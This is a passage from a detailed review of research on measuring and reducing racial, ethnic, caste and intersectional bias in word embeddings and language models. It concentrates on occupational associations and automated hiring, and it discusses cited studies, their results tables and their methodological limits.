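In this invented example, the group vectors for White, Black and Roma names have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each job then has one coordinate for its association with each group, and other coordinates for the rest of its meaning. Removing the Black–White direction replaces the job's White and Black coordinates with their average.

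| Job | White, Black and Roma coordinates before | Coordinates after | Roma minus White, before | Roma minus White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleaner | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| lawyer | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| driver | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

After debiasing, "cleaner" is as strongly associated with Roma names as it was before. Its gap between Roma and White names narrows slightly, but only because the word has moved closer to the White names. The gap for "lawyer" halves. "Driver" was equally close to White and Roma names, but debiasing creates a gap. The arithmetic would be the same for Arab or Indigenous names.

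Real group vectors usually overlap. If *b* is the Black–White direction, with length 1, and *r* is the Roma group vector, then removing *b* from a job's vector *w* changes its dot product with the Roma names to

$$w'\cdot r=w\cdot r-(w\cdot b)(r\cdot b)$$

Debiasing leaves the association unchanged if the Roma names have no component along *b*. If the names lean towards the Black end, debiasing weakens their association with jobs that also lean that way and strengthens their association with jobs that lean towards the White end.

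Debiasing for one group may also help others. In *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022) cite psychology research finding that people who reject one social group tend to reject others. They found that removing gender bias from a program that detects abusive comments also reduced its racial and religious bias. They also found that biases can be negatively correlated, so reducing one may increase another.

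Experiments on language models have had similarly mixed results. *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2024) targeted gender, race or religion separately and found that the other biases mostly did not get worse, though targeting all of them together worked best. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that targeting one bias sometimes reduced others and sometimes worsened them. The largest side effects were for religion, but the test had relatively few examples on religion, so chance may explain part of their size. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) found that one technique, Self-Debias, reduced gender, racial and religious bias in all four models tested. The survey covered only English and left other cultures to future work. All these experiments treat race as a single category,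 so they can't show whether a method built around Black and White Americans helps other racial or ethnic groups.

### Debiasing with thousands of first names

Cafferata and Beiró (2026), in *Name-Based Embedding Debiasing*, tried to cover many groups at once without labelling any of them. They took 12,447 names from US baby-name records, counting some twice because "John" and "john" have separate vectors. They then calculated the difference between the two names' vectors in each of a million random pairs, using GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words and punctuation marks from the web. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions of these differences, and removed from every word's vector the directions that together accounted for 35% of the variation.

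The new WEAT lists rely mostly on cultural words, such as "kabuki" and "samurai" for Asia and "mariachi" and "empanada" for Latin America, because a test on the same names would reveal little. Each row in the table, except the gender test, shows how much more strongly the first group's words are associated with pleasantness than the second group's.

| Comparison | Original GloVe | Hard-debiased for gender | Name-based debiasing |
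|---|---|---|---|
| Science and arts, with male and female words | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Caucasian and Black | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Western and Asian | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Anglo-American and Latin American | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Christian and Muslim | 1.21 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| Heteronormative and queer | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Young and old | 0.26 | 0.24 | −0.08 |

These figures are probably WEAT's raw sums, not effect sizes, because results for some control words exceed 2, the maximum effect size for groups of equal size. The sums depend on the length of the lists, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

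Hard debiasing for gender removed the gender association but left all the others almost unchanged, which is fairly direct evidence that debiasing for one characteristic doesn't automatically help with another.

Name-based debiasing helped more groups, but unevenly. The Latin American gap almost disappeared, the religious gap fell by about two thirds and the Black–White gap fell by a little over 40%. The Asian gap hardly changed, which is consistent with Swinger and colleagues finding no cluster of Asian American first names. No gap grew, although the age gap reversed slightly. Names may explain some of the fall in the religious gap, because the Christian list includes Peter, Paul and Mary and the Muslim list includes Omar, Ali and Fatima.

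A general loss of meaning doesn't explain these reductions. The vectors still linked flowers with pleasantness more strongly than they did insects, as expected, and the score for this link fell only from 2.24 to 2.14. The vectors also agreed slightly better with human ratings of word similarity on all five standard tests.

Gender-neutral GloVe had an even lower Black–White score, 0.22, but this doesn't show that gender-neutral training reduces racial bias. Zhao and colleagues trained those vectors on Wikipedia, whereas the original vectors in this comparison were trained on web text, so the score might have been low even without debiasing. Cafferata and Beiró suspect that the gender-neutral vectors have lost meaning, since their score for flowers and insects was only 1.18.

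The only tests on occupations concerned gender. The average gender component of job titles fell from 0.106 to 0.064, and the correlation between a job's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell from 0.800 to 0.701. It is still unknown whether the method weakens the link between any ethnic group and any job.

Leaving out the labels also doesn't give every group equal weight. If 1% of the names belong to one group, only about 2% of random pairs compare a name from that group with one from outside it. The direction that distinguishes the group then contributes little to the total variation, so the method could easily keep it. This problem would affect Roma or Native American names in American records, if they were common enough to be included at all.

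### Māori and caste

Yogarajan, Dobbie and Gouk (2023), in *Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, examine the standard racial word sets from a New Zealand perspective. Sets such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian", or "Africa", "America" and "China", leave out Māori. The researchers suggest replacements such as "Māori", "European" and "Asian", along with test sentences that use Māori names such as Nikau.

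When researchers gave GPT-2 an opening about "two brown Māori men", it wrote that the men were seen in a car and arrested. When the opening was about "two white kiwi men", it described people who actively help their community. These are single examples, and the researchers did not measure how well existing debiasing methods work for Māori. Lists of local terms can also be ambiguous. "Kiwi" is a colloquial word for any New Zealander, as well as a bird and a fruit, and "Pākehā" usually refers to White New Zealanders but can include everyone who isn't Māori.

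Caste raises a more basic difficulty because many castes have traditional occupations. *FairI Tales* (2025), a study of fairness in Indian settings, lists priesthood as the traditional occupation of Brahmins and sweeping as that of a caste historically treated as untouchable. Debiasing usually treats job titles as neutral words, but "priest" and "sweeper" are hard to count as neutral in Indian text.

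It is also not obvious that a program should erase every link between a group and an occupation. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) prompted a language model to name the community that traditionally disposed of dead animals and worked in tanneries, and the output was "Chamar". That answer is defensible for a question about history, but the same association would be harmful in software that screens job applicants. The study's remedy, designed for India, adjusts the model's output during generation and made the results more even across castes.

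Researchers have had to write separate tests for caste. *Indian-BhED* (2023) covers stereotypes of Brahmins as scholarly and of Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable, as uneducated. *BhashaKritika* (2025) uses hand-written Hindi word lists to run WEAT on caste, religion and region. No published experiment appears to have tested whether debiasing for race lowers bias scores on such tests. Removing a direction derived from Black and White American names would help only if that direction overlapped with caste, perhaps through a shared stereotype such as "uneducated".

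### People who belong to two groups at once

Even complete lists for race and gender can miss a bias against people of a particular race and gender. The table shows how similar an invented job is to four sets of names.

| Names | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Black | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

The job is equally close to Black and White names, and to men's and women's names. It has no component along the race or gender direction, so removing both directions leaves it unchanged. Yet it is three times as similar to Black women's names as to Black men's. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the gender gap among Black names, 0.2, with the gap among White names, −0.2.

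Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, give "hair weaves" as an example of a term people stereotypically associate with African American women, but not with African Americans or women in general. Their method builds a separate subspace for combinations of groups. They report that the method works, which supports treating such biases as more than the sum of racial and gender bias.

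*Unequal Representations* (Lepori, 2020) tests whether embeddings represent Black women differently from both White women and Black men. It takes ten names from each of two groups and ten words for a concept, such as being female, and calculates how dissimilar each pair of the 30 words is. It then compares these dissimilarities with two idealised patterns. In one, the first group's names cluster with the concept words and the second group's names are separate, and in the other the groups are reversed. The table shows each pattern's average fit over 100 random samples.

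| Vectors | Groups compared | Concept | Fit if the concept belongs with the first group | Fit if it belongs with the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, names | Black women, Black men | Female | 0.375 | 0.176 |
| GloVe, names | Black women, White women | Female | 0.091 | 0.669 |
| GloVe, names | Black women, Black men | Black | 0.174 | 0.298 |
| BERT, names | Black women, Black men | Female | 0.116 | 0.323 |
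| BERT, names | White women, White men | Female | 0.373 | 0.020 |
| BERT, sentences | Black women, White women | Female | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| BERT, sentences | Black women, Black men | Black | 0.253 | 0.289 |

In GloVe, Black women's names are closer to female words than Black men's names are, but much less close than White women's names. Black women's names are also less closely tied to the concept of being Black than Black men's names. Lepori concludes that the embedding represents women as White by default and Black people as male by default.

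BERT did not even link female words more with Black women's names than with Black men's names, though it did so correctly for White names. The study therefore switched to sentences such as "The Black woman is here", which gave the same pattern as GloVe but with small differences.

The names used to compare White and Black women in GloVe may differ in more than race. Black women's names are probably rarer in the training text, which would make their vectors less reliable. The words for "Black" in the GloVe test are mostly names of countries, and these might appear near Black men's names in news about sport or politics. All the differences are statistically significant, but the samples come from the same lists, so significance doesn't show that other names would give the same result. The study did not test occupations.

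If the finding holds more widely, a gender direction drawn from common American first names would mainly describe White women, and removing it could leave more gender information in the vectors for Black women's names than in those for White women's names.

### Warmth and competence in place of group lists

Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, list the content of stereotypes instead of the groups. In the psychological model they use, people judge other groups by warmth (friendliness and trustworthiness) and competence (ability and assertiveness). They chose 15 word pairs for each dimension, such as "sociable" and "unsociable" or "able" and "unable", and removed the subspace formed by the main directions of the differences between paired words.

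They tested the result on race and occupations together, using a comparison of profession rankings that Dev and Phillips had reported only for gender. One ranking orders professions by their similarity to European American names, and the other by their similarity to African American names. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical.

| Way of removing the subspace | With racial name lists | With warmth and competence |
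|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Subtracting the bias vector from every word | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Linear projection | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Partial projection | 0.99 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.96 without any racial words looks like a success. However, ordinary linear projection hardly helped with either set of words, so most of the gain must come from what partial projection does differently. Its formula is

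$$w'=\mu+r(w)+\beta\,f(\lVert r(w)\rVert)\,v$$

Here *v* is the bias direction, *r*(*w*) is the word's vector without its component along *v*, and *μ* is the average of the words that define the direction. The last term restores part of the bias component, *β*, and restores more of it when *r*(*w*) is short, which is meant to spare words that refer to a group by definition.

The formula also adds *μ* to every word, which makes the two groups' average name vectors point in more similar directions. The two rankings of professions could therefore agree better even if the formula removes little bias. Repeating the test with randomly chosen word pairs would show how much of the 0.96 depends on warmth and competence.

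The method also reduces the vectors' quality. Accuracy on Google's analogy test fell from 0.39 to 0.29, and agreement with human similarity ratings on one test fell from 0.50 to 0.33. Removing gender, race and age with separate lists lowered the scores slightly more, to 0.25 and 0.27. Losing information about competence is a particular concern for hiring software, because its matching needs to rely partly on the link between job titles and skill.

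The approach assumes that harmful associations can be described in terms of warmth and competence, but some occupational links don't fit. For example, Swinger and colleagues found "cricketer" near names such as Kamal, an association that is neither warm nor cold and has little to do with ability.

In *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to large language models and again found that it performed about as well as group-specific debiasing. In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to BERT. They retrained the model to make its vectors for names perpendicular to those for words about warmth and competence, with a second term in the objective to keep the vectors close to their original values.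 They tested the model only on names they had not used in the retraining.

| Association in BERT | Effect size before | Effect size after |
|---|---|---|
| European American names with warmth, African American names with coldness | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| European American names with competence, African American names with incompetence | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| European American men's names with warmth, Mexican American women's with coldness | 0.43 | −0.03 |
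| European American men's names with competence, Mexican American women's with incompetence | 0.51 | −0.04 |

The link between these Mexican American women's names and stereotypes specific to that group also fell, from 0.50 to 0.08, although the training had not used those stereotypes. This is good evidence that reducing general associations can reduce more specific ones. It is weaker evidence that debiasing helps groups whose names were not used, because the researchers supplied names for each group they wanted to protect. They also warn that warmth and competence may not capture stereotypes of immigrants well, and they did not test whether the model's decisions changed.

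In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (January 2026), Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag extended warmth-and-competence debiasing to pairs of identities. They paired about 40 gender terms with about 40 race terms, combined each pair's vectors by adding them or joining them end to end, and debiased the results in three static embeddings.

Kocadag and colleagues' scores on the Embedding Coherence Test, between 0.998 and 1, are not comparable with the 0.96 for race. They compare each identity's ranking before debiasing with its ranking afterwards, whereas Omrani and colleagues used the test to compare two groups. A method that did nothing would score exactly 1, so the high scores show that debiasing preserved most of the structure, not that it removed bias.

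Adding two vectors also can't capture the kind of bias in the invented example of four groups. For a job *w*, a gender term *g* and a race term *r*,

$$w\cdot(g+r)=w\cdot g+w\cdot r$$

If the vectors for "Black" and "woman" are added to represent a Black woman, her score is the sum of the scores for the two words. Joining the vectors end to end has the same effect if the job is compared with each half separately. Capturing an association that applies to Black women but not to Black people or women in general would require vectors learned from text about Black women.

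### Names and self-descriptions as stand-ins for groups

The penalty in *What's in a Name?* discourages a classifier from linking names with occupations, without requiring anyone to label the names by group. Because the finished classifier doesn't use names, a woman called Alex can benefit even though her name doesn't reveal her gender.

On the income records, the penalty had cut the racial gap from 12.0 to 8.0 points. A stronger penalty cut it to 3.8 points but lowered the average true positive rate by 7.3%. The gender gap disappeared only when that rate fell to 50%, no better than guessing between high and low earners.

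The effect was much smaller on the online biographies, which are closer to real hiring data. The racial gap fell from 5.1 to 4.8 points, and the largest gap in any occupation fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The researchers suspect that the classifier, which had a separate weight for each of more than 11,000 words, fitted its training data too closely.

All these figures compare White people with everyone else, so they could hide a group that gained nothing. The formula for the penalty suggests that small groups may gain least. If a group makes up a share *q* of the people in an occupation, the covariance between the classifier's confidence and the name vectors is

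$$q(1-q)\,(p_1-p_0)\,(n_1-n_0)$$

where *p*₁ and *n*₁ are the group's average confidence and name vector, and *p*₀ and *n*₀ are everyone else's. With the same differences in confidence and names, a group that makes up 30% of an occupation contributes about 21 times as much to the penalty as one that makes up 1%.

The study also tested a version that sorts the names into clusters and penalizes differences between the clusters. It gives every pair of clusters equal weight, so it could protect a small group better, but only if that group's names form their own cluster. On the biographies, it reduced the racial gap to 4.7 points. Neither version can do much for people whose names aren't distinctive of their group, such as many Black Americans, unless the classifier treats them similarly to people whose names are. An article by two of the researchers adds that the method doesn't address biases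 based on traits that names don't reveal, such as disability.

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses people's descriptions of themselves instead of their names. Its method, H-SAL, finds the directions along which the vectors for people's posts vary most closely with the vectors for their profiles, then removes those directions from the post vectors. The researchers tested it on a program that predicts whether answers on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites are helpful. H-SAL often matched or outperformed methods that used explicit labels for characteristics such as gender, country and reputation.

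The tests did not cover race, and the country labels included only the five most common countries on each site, so the results provide little evidence about small groups. The method would also need changes before it could be used in hiring. One of the example profiles begins with "Director of Information Technology", and removing whatever varies with such descriptions could remove the information about a person's work that a recruiter needs.

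## Occupational bias in current language models and attempts to remove it

A static embedding has one vector for "housekeeper" to compare with the vectors for a list of surnames. A current language model starts with a stored vector for each word or piece of a word, and each of its layers then computes new ones from the surrounding text. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, study two small models, including Google's Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers. In Gemma 2B, a sentence about a housekeeper produces at least 18 vectors for the word, each with 2,048 numbers, and another sentence produces different ones. Debiasing only the stored vectors would still allow later layers to rebuild a link between the job and a group from the rest of the text.

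Researchers now use four kinds of measurement in place of the occupation-group similarity score.

| Measurement | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Generated jobs | The occupations a model writes for members of each group |
| Ratings and decisions | A model's answers about candidates who differ only in race |
| CV matching | The cosine similarity between a job description and CVs that differ only in the name |
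| Internal directions | How far a model's internal vectors lie along a direction for race or competence |

### Jobs that models write for each group

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) had the smallest version of GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The Hispanic woman works as a" and counted the jobs in the completions. This model was then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They collected 7,000 completions for each of 28 descriptions of men and women, most of which also gave an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation. Another 200,000 completions began with first names from five parts of the world. They compared the results with US labour statistics for 2019.

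| Group | GPT-2's most frequent job | Most common job in the labour data |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | waitress (14%) | nurse (5%) |
| Black women | waitress (18%) | nursing or home health aide (7%) |
| Hispanic women | waitress (16%) | maid, housekeeper or cleaner (5%) |
| White women | waitress (17%) | teacher (4%) |
| Asian men | waiter (9%) | software developer (11%) |
| Black men | security guard (8%) | truck driver (6%) |
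| Hispanic men | security guard (9%) | construction labourer (6%) |
| White men | waiter or security guard (6% each) | manager (4%) |

Gender affected the answers more than ethnicity did. Statistical models of which job GPT-2 would name explained about 3.2 percentage points more of the variation, on average, when they included gender. Letting the effect of gender differ between ethnic groups added only 0.4 points.

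The results for Asian men differ greatly from those for Garg and colleagues' Google News vectors, which placed Asian surnames near "professor" and "physicist". Part of the difference may come from using labels instead of surnames, since Kirk and colleagues found that first names changed the jobs GPT-2 generated less than explicit descriptions did.

They also report that GPT-2 reproduces the ethnic makeup of individual jobs accurately, but their calculation makes agreement easier. They had prompted the model equally often for each of eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, so they rescaled each combination's share of a job's mentions:

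$$\text{adjusted share}=\text{GPT-2's share}\times\frac{\text{group's share of the workforce}}{12.5\%}$$

If GPT-2 named a job equally often for all eight combinations, each would have 12.5% of the mentions, and the formula would convert that into the group's share of the whole workforce. A model with no ethnic associations would therefore look accurate for any job whose staff resembled the workforce. Its errors would also tend to be small for small groups, and Kirk and colleagues found the best agreement for Asian and Black workers.

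Rescaling doesn't affect the ranking of jobs within a group, and those rankings also agreed with the labour data. But gender could explain much of that agreement. A model that had learned only that most nurses are women would rank nursing high for Black, Asian, Hispanic and White women alike.

In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues asked five Llama models for advice for a friend who had lost a job and might have to return to a country such as Colombia or Canada. They varied the country, the friend's pronouns and the language of the prompt, and collected 300,000 responses. Some models recommended service work more often to people from countries such as Colombia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Even when a model looked balanced by country and by gender separately, particular combinations of the two could still be linked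 to particular jobs.

Llama 3 Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, spread occupations much more evenly than the base Llama 3, but sample size may exaggerate the difference. In English, the base model produced 7,837 job suggestions and the Instruct model produced 281,124. That averages about 14 and 511 suggestions, respectively, for each combination of 25 countries and 22 categories of work, so chance alone would make the base model look more uneven. The study measures bias as deviation from a perfectly even distribution, and it covers country of origin, not race.

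### Matching CVs to job descriptions

CV matching is the closest successor to the occupation-group similarity score because it still compares vectors. *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening* (2023) uses word embeddings for this task and tests whether job postings associated with one ethnic group tend to match CVs from the same background.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three newer models that turn a whole document into one vector. All three derive from Mistral 7B, an open language model. The researchers took 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, teachers and chief executives, and put a name at the top of each CV. The first names came from a list of 120 associated with Black or White men or women. The surname was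 always Williams, which Black and White Americans are about equally likely to have.

For a job description *j* and a CV *r*, the underlying comparison is

$$\cos(j,r_{\text{White name}})-\cos(j,r_{\text{Black name}})$$

This resembles the earlier score, with a job description in place of a job title and a named CV in place of a group vector. Wilson and Caliskan selected the CVs most similar to each job description and checked whether each group appeared among them equally often, rather than averaging the differences.

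White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests, and women's names had one in 11.1%. These percentages would fit 27 tests, one for each of the nine occupations in each of the three models, with White names ahead in 23 and women's names ahead in three. Black men's names did worst, and in some comparisons with another group they were at a disadvantage in every test. Black women's names did better than Black men's, and this gender gap was much larger than the one among White names.

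These are percentages of tests, so they do not measure the size of the advantage. On average, the cosine similarity between a CV and a job description was only 0.0437 higher when the CV was for the right occupation. The scores of identical CVs under different names probably differ by much less, and a tiny difference can decide which copy is selected. The experiment therefore shows which group the models favour among equally qualified candidates, but not how often a name would outweigh better qualifications.

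The direction of the result also depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan used one set of names in which the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in text as the Black men's names, to reflect the size of the two populations, and other sets matched differently. Changing the matching could reverse which race the models favoured in most tests. Rare names caused the same problem in static embeddings, but here either choice can be justified, because equal frequency isolates race better and unequal frequency is closer to the applications an employer receives.

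Shorter CVs increased the number of biased outcomes by up to 22.2%, presumably because the name then makes up a larger share of the text. A company that stores only a summary of each CV could therefore make its matching less fair.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, used WEAT to test embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen families, but only for gender bias. Job advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" were closer to male words than advertisements with words such as "supportive" were, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The two sets advertised different jobs, such as sales strategist and patient care coordinator, so style alone doesn't explain the effect.

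### Yes-or-no decisions about candidates

Models that generate text can also evaluate job candidates directly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models real advertisements for entry-level American jobs, along with invented candidates. In each of 24,024 pairs, the two candidates had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The task was to decide whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview.

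The table gives the White invitation rate minus the Black one, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| Model | Gap | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | −0.16 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Yes |
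| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | No |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that economists found in a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

Gao and colleagues suggest that later models changed because of post-training, in which developers adjust a model's answers after it has learned from text. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Only one model in the study dates from 2023, so the results are better evidence about recent models than about a general change since 2023.

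A small gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The published gap implies that it chose only the Black candidate in about 2,183 of these pairs and only the White candidate in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but in each pair a candidate's name changed the outcome. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 547 pairs. An employer comparing the two models would want to know both the gap and the number of changed decisions.

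*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) gave models the same CV with a Black, Hispanic or White name, or with no name. Some models scored the named CVs lower than the nameless version, and others scored them higher. One version of Gemini gave an underqualified candidate's CV a lower score with a name from any of the three groups than with no name. Since White names also lost points, this is evidence that having a name affects the score, and only differences between the groups' losses would indicate racial bias.

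All these candidates are invented, and most commercial screening tools are closed to outside researchers. Courts may force some disclosure. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face a class action. The plaintiffs allege that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Wilson and Caliskan note in a 2025 summary of their work, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, that few laws require companies to audit such systems.

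### How the wording of an advertisement changes the result

In their main experiment, Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the advertisement as well as the candidate's race. They wrote 20 pairs of advertisements, with both advertisements in each pair for the same job. One version welcomed people from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for qualities such as a "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style, which research on elite employers links to the exclusion of minority candidates.

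Six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) then played two roles. As a recruitment agent, each model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate of a stated race. As a job seeker of a stated race, it rated its interest in the job.

| Race or ethnicity stated | Agent, inclusive wording | Agent, exclusionary wording | Job seeker, inclusive wording | Job seeker, exclusionary wording |
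|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 8.48 | 6.88 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 8.43 | 7.35 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 8.52 | 7.27 |
| None | Not tested | Not tested | 8.18 | 7.45 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi emphasise that exclusionary wording lowered the agents' scores most for non-White candidates. These candidates' scores fell further because they started higher, and White candidates had the lowest average score under both inclusive and exclusionary wording. The averages also hide differences between models. Under exclusionary wording, Mistral rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones, while under inclusive wording Gemma 3 rated some non-White candidates as much as 2.03 points above White ones.

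The job-seeker results fit the idea of a penalty better. Exclusionary wording reduced interest by 0.73 points when no race was stated and by about the same amount for a White job seeker, but by 1.60 points for a Black job seeker, who had the lowest score.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much race would matter in practice. The agent received no information about skills or experience, so candidates differed only in race (or, in a separate experiment, gender). It also had to recommend jobs to candidates rather than select candidates for a job. If it showed a Black candidate an advertisement that welcomes underrepresented applicants, that choice may simply reflect the advertisement's wording. Still, an audit that uses only one style of advertisement could miss an effect that another style would reveal.

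### A direction for competence

Word associations can also be measured inside a model. Fuentes and Mueller, whose study of hidden bias came up at the start, looked for a direction that represents how expert a model takes someone to be. They averaged a model's internal vectors for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences by self-described beginners, and subtracted one average from the other:

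$$e=\bar h_{\text{expert}}-\bar h_{\text{novice}},\qquad \text{score}=h\cdot\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

Here *h* is the vector at the end of a prompt. The calculation resembles a group vector difference, but the direction captures differences in expertise instead of race. The researchers then checked whether prompts that mentioned different groups received different scores.

One study tested three open models with 100 questions from each of 20 professions, adding a phrase such as "I'm Hispanic". Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave relatively high scores to Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race.

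However, Fuentes and Mueller report that the overall differences by race and gender were not significant, so the evidence for hidden racial bias is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Differences were larger within some professions, but comparing many professions makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance.

In the hiring task, the researchers added or subtracted this direction while the models assessed 111 CVs for an information technology job. Each CV had four versions, with names for a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman.

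| Model | Invited to join, moved towards novice | Unchanged | Moved towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Without this intervention, neither hiring rates nor expertise scores differed significantly by race, though the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The margin of error for Gemma-2-2B's hiring rates was about plus or minus nine percentage points, much wider than the gaps Gao and colleagues found.

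### Early attempts to reduce ethnic bias in BERT

Ahn and Oh (2021), in *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT*, studied versions of BERT for six languages. They had the models fill in the blank in sentences of the form "A person from ___ is a professor", using 30 countries and 70 social positions. The positions included occupations and legal statuses such as "refugee". The countries associated with a position varied by language. For "enemy", the English model's top answer was America, followed by Iraq, while the Korean model's was Japan.

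Common country names would win many of these comparisons anyway. Ahn and Oh therefore divided each name's probability by its probability when the social position was also blank. Their Categorical Bias score is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio across countries, averaged over all the sentences:

$$\text{CB}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{sentences}}\ \operatorname*{Var}_{n\in N}\left(\log\frac{p(n\mid\text{position})}{p(n\mid\text{blank})}\right)$$

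A score of zero means that naming the position changes every country's probability by the same factor. As with the standard of equal association, any variation in that factor counts as bias, regardless of the real workforce's makeup.

They tried two remedies. The first replaced each model with a multilingual BERT, in the hope that different cultures' biases would offset one another. The second rotated a model's vectors to line up with those of the English BERT, which had the lowest score, using words from translated sentences as anchors. Both worked best when combined with fine-tuning, which is further training on ordinary text.

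| Language | Original BERT | Fine-tuning only | Random alignment and fine-tuning | English alignment and fine-tuning | Multilingual BERT and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.85 | 5.60 | 4.48 | 3.99 | 0.70 |
| Spanish | 12.37 | 10.60 | 10.06 | 9.89 | 0.96 |
| Korean | 15.29 | 7.00 | 6.09 | 5.62 | 261.24 |
| Turkish | 8.33 | 3.74 | 3.45 | 2.98 | 3.05 |
| Chinese | 65.41 | 44.42 | 43.37 | 43.69 | 21.72 |

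Alignment with English explains only a little of the reduction in bias. In Korean, fine-tuning alone accounts for most of it, and a random alignment reduced bias nearly as much as the English one. A rotation preserves every angle between vectors, so it turns the direction in which groups differ rather than removing it, as seed-based debiasing does. Any reduction therefore has to come from retraining the layer that converts the vectors into words.

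The score may also measure problems other than prejudice. A variance of 261 means that the ratios for different countries typically differ by a factor of about ten million, whereas the English model's original score of 0.81 corresponds to a factor of about 2.5. The multilingual model learned from relatively little Korean text, so its poor grasp of Korean is a more likely cause of the high variance than extreme ethnic bias.

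### Finding the part of a model that responds to race

Nguyen and Tan removed racial information from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B while the models were making decisions. They gave the models short profiles of invented university or job applicants, with names typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White Americans, and the models answered yes or no. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants, while Llama favoured Asian and Latino applicants for jobs. Gao and colleagues' finding that recent models favour Black names or neither group therefore doesn't hold for every small model.

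Asking the models to be fair did not work. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma not to discriminate, its bias score for hiring rose from 8.55 to 20.34. The score is the standard deviation of the model's decisions for the same profile under four racial groups, multiplied by 100 and averaged over profiles. It is 0 if the model always treats the four versions of a profile alike and 50 if the model always accepts two and rejects two. Other instructions made Gemma reject everyone.

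To find where the model represents race, the researchers ran it on two applicants with different names and qualifications. They then copied part of the internal vector for the first applicant, *s*, into the vector for the second, *t*:

$$h'_t=P_\perp h_t+P_R\,h_s$$

Here *P_R* picks out the candidate "race subspace" and *P*⊥ keeps everything else. The search adjusts the subspace to make the model's answer match the one it would give if the second applicant had the first one's name. In Gemma, the best subspace produced the matching answer in about 85% of tests.

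Nguyen and Tan then either replaced the race part of each vector with an average over all the groups, or deleted it.

| Gemma's task | Intervention | Bias score | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
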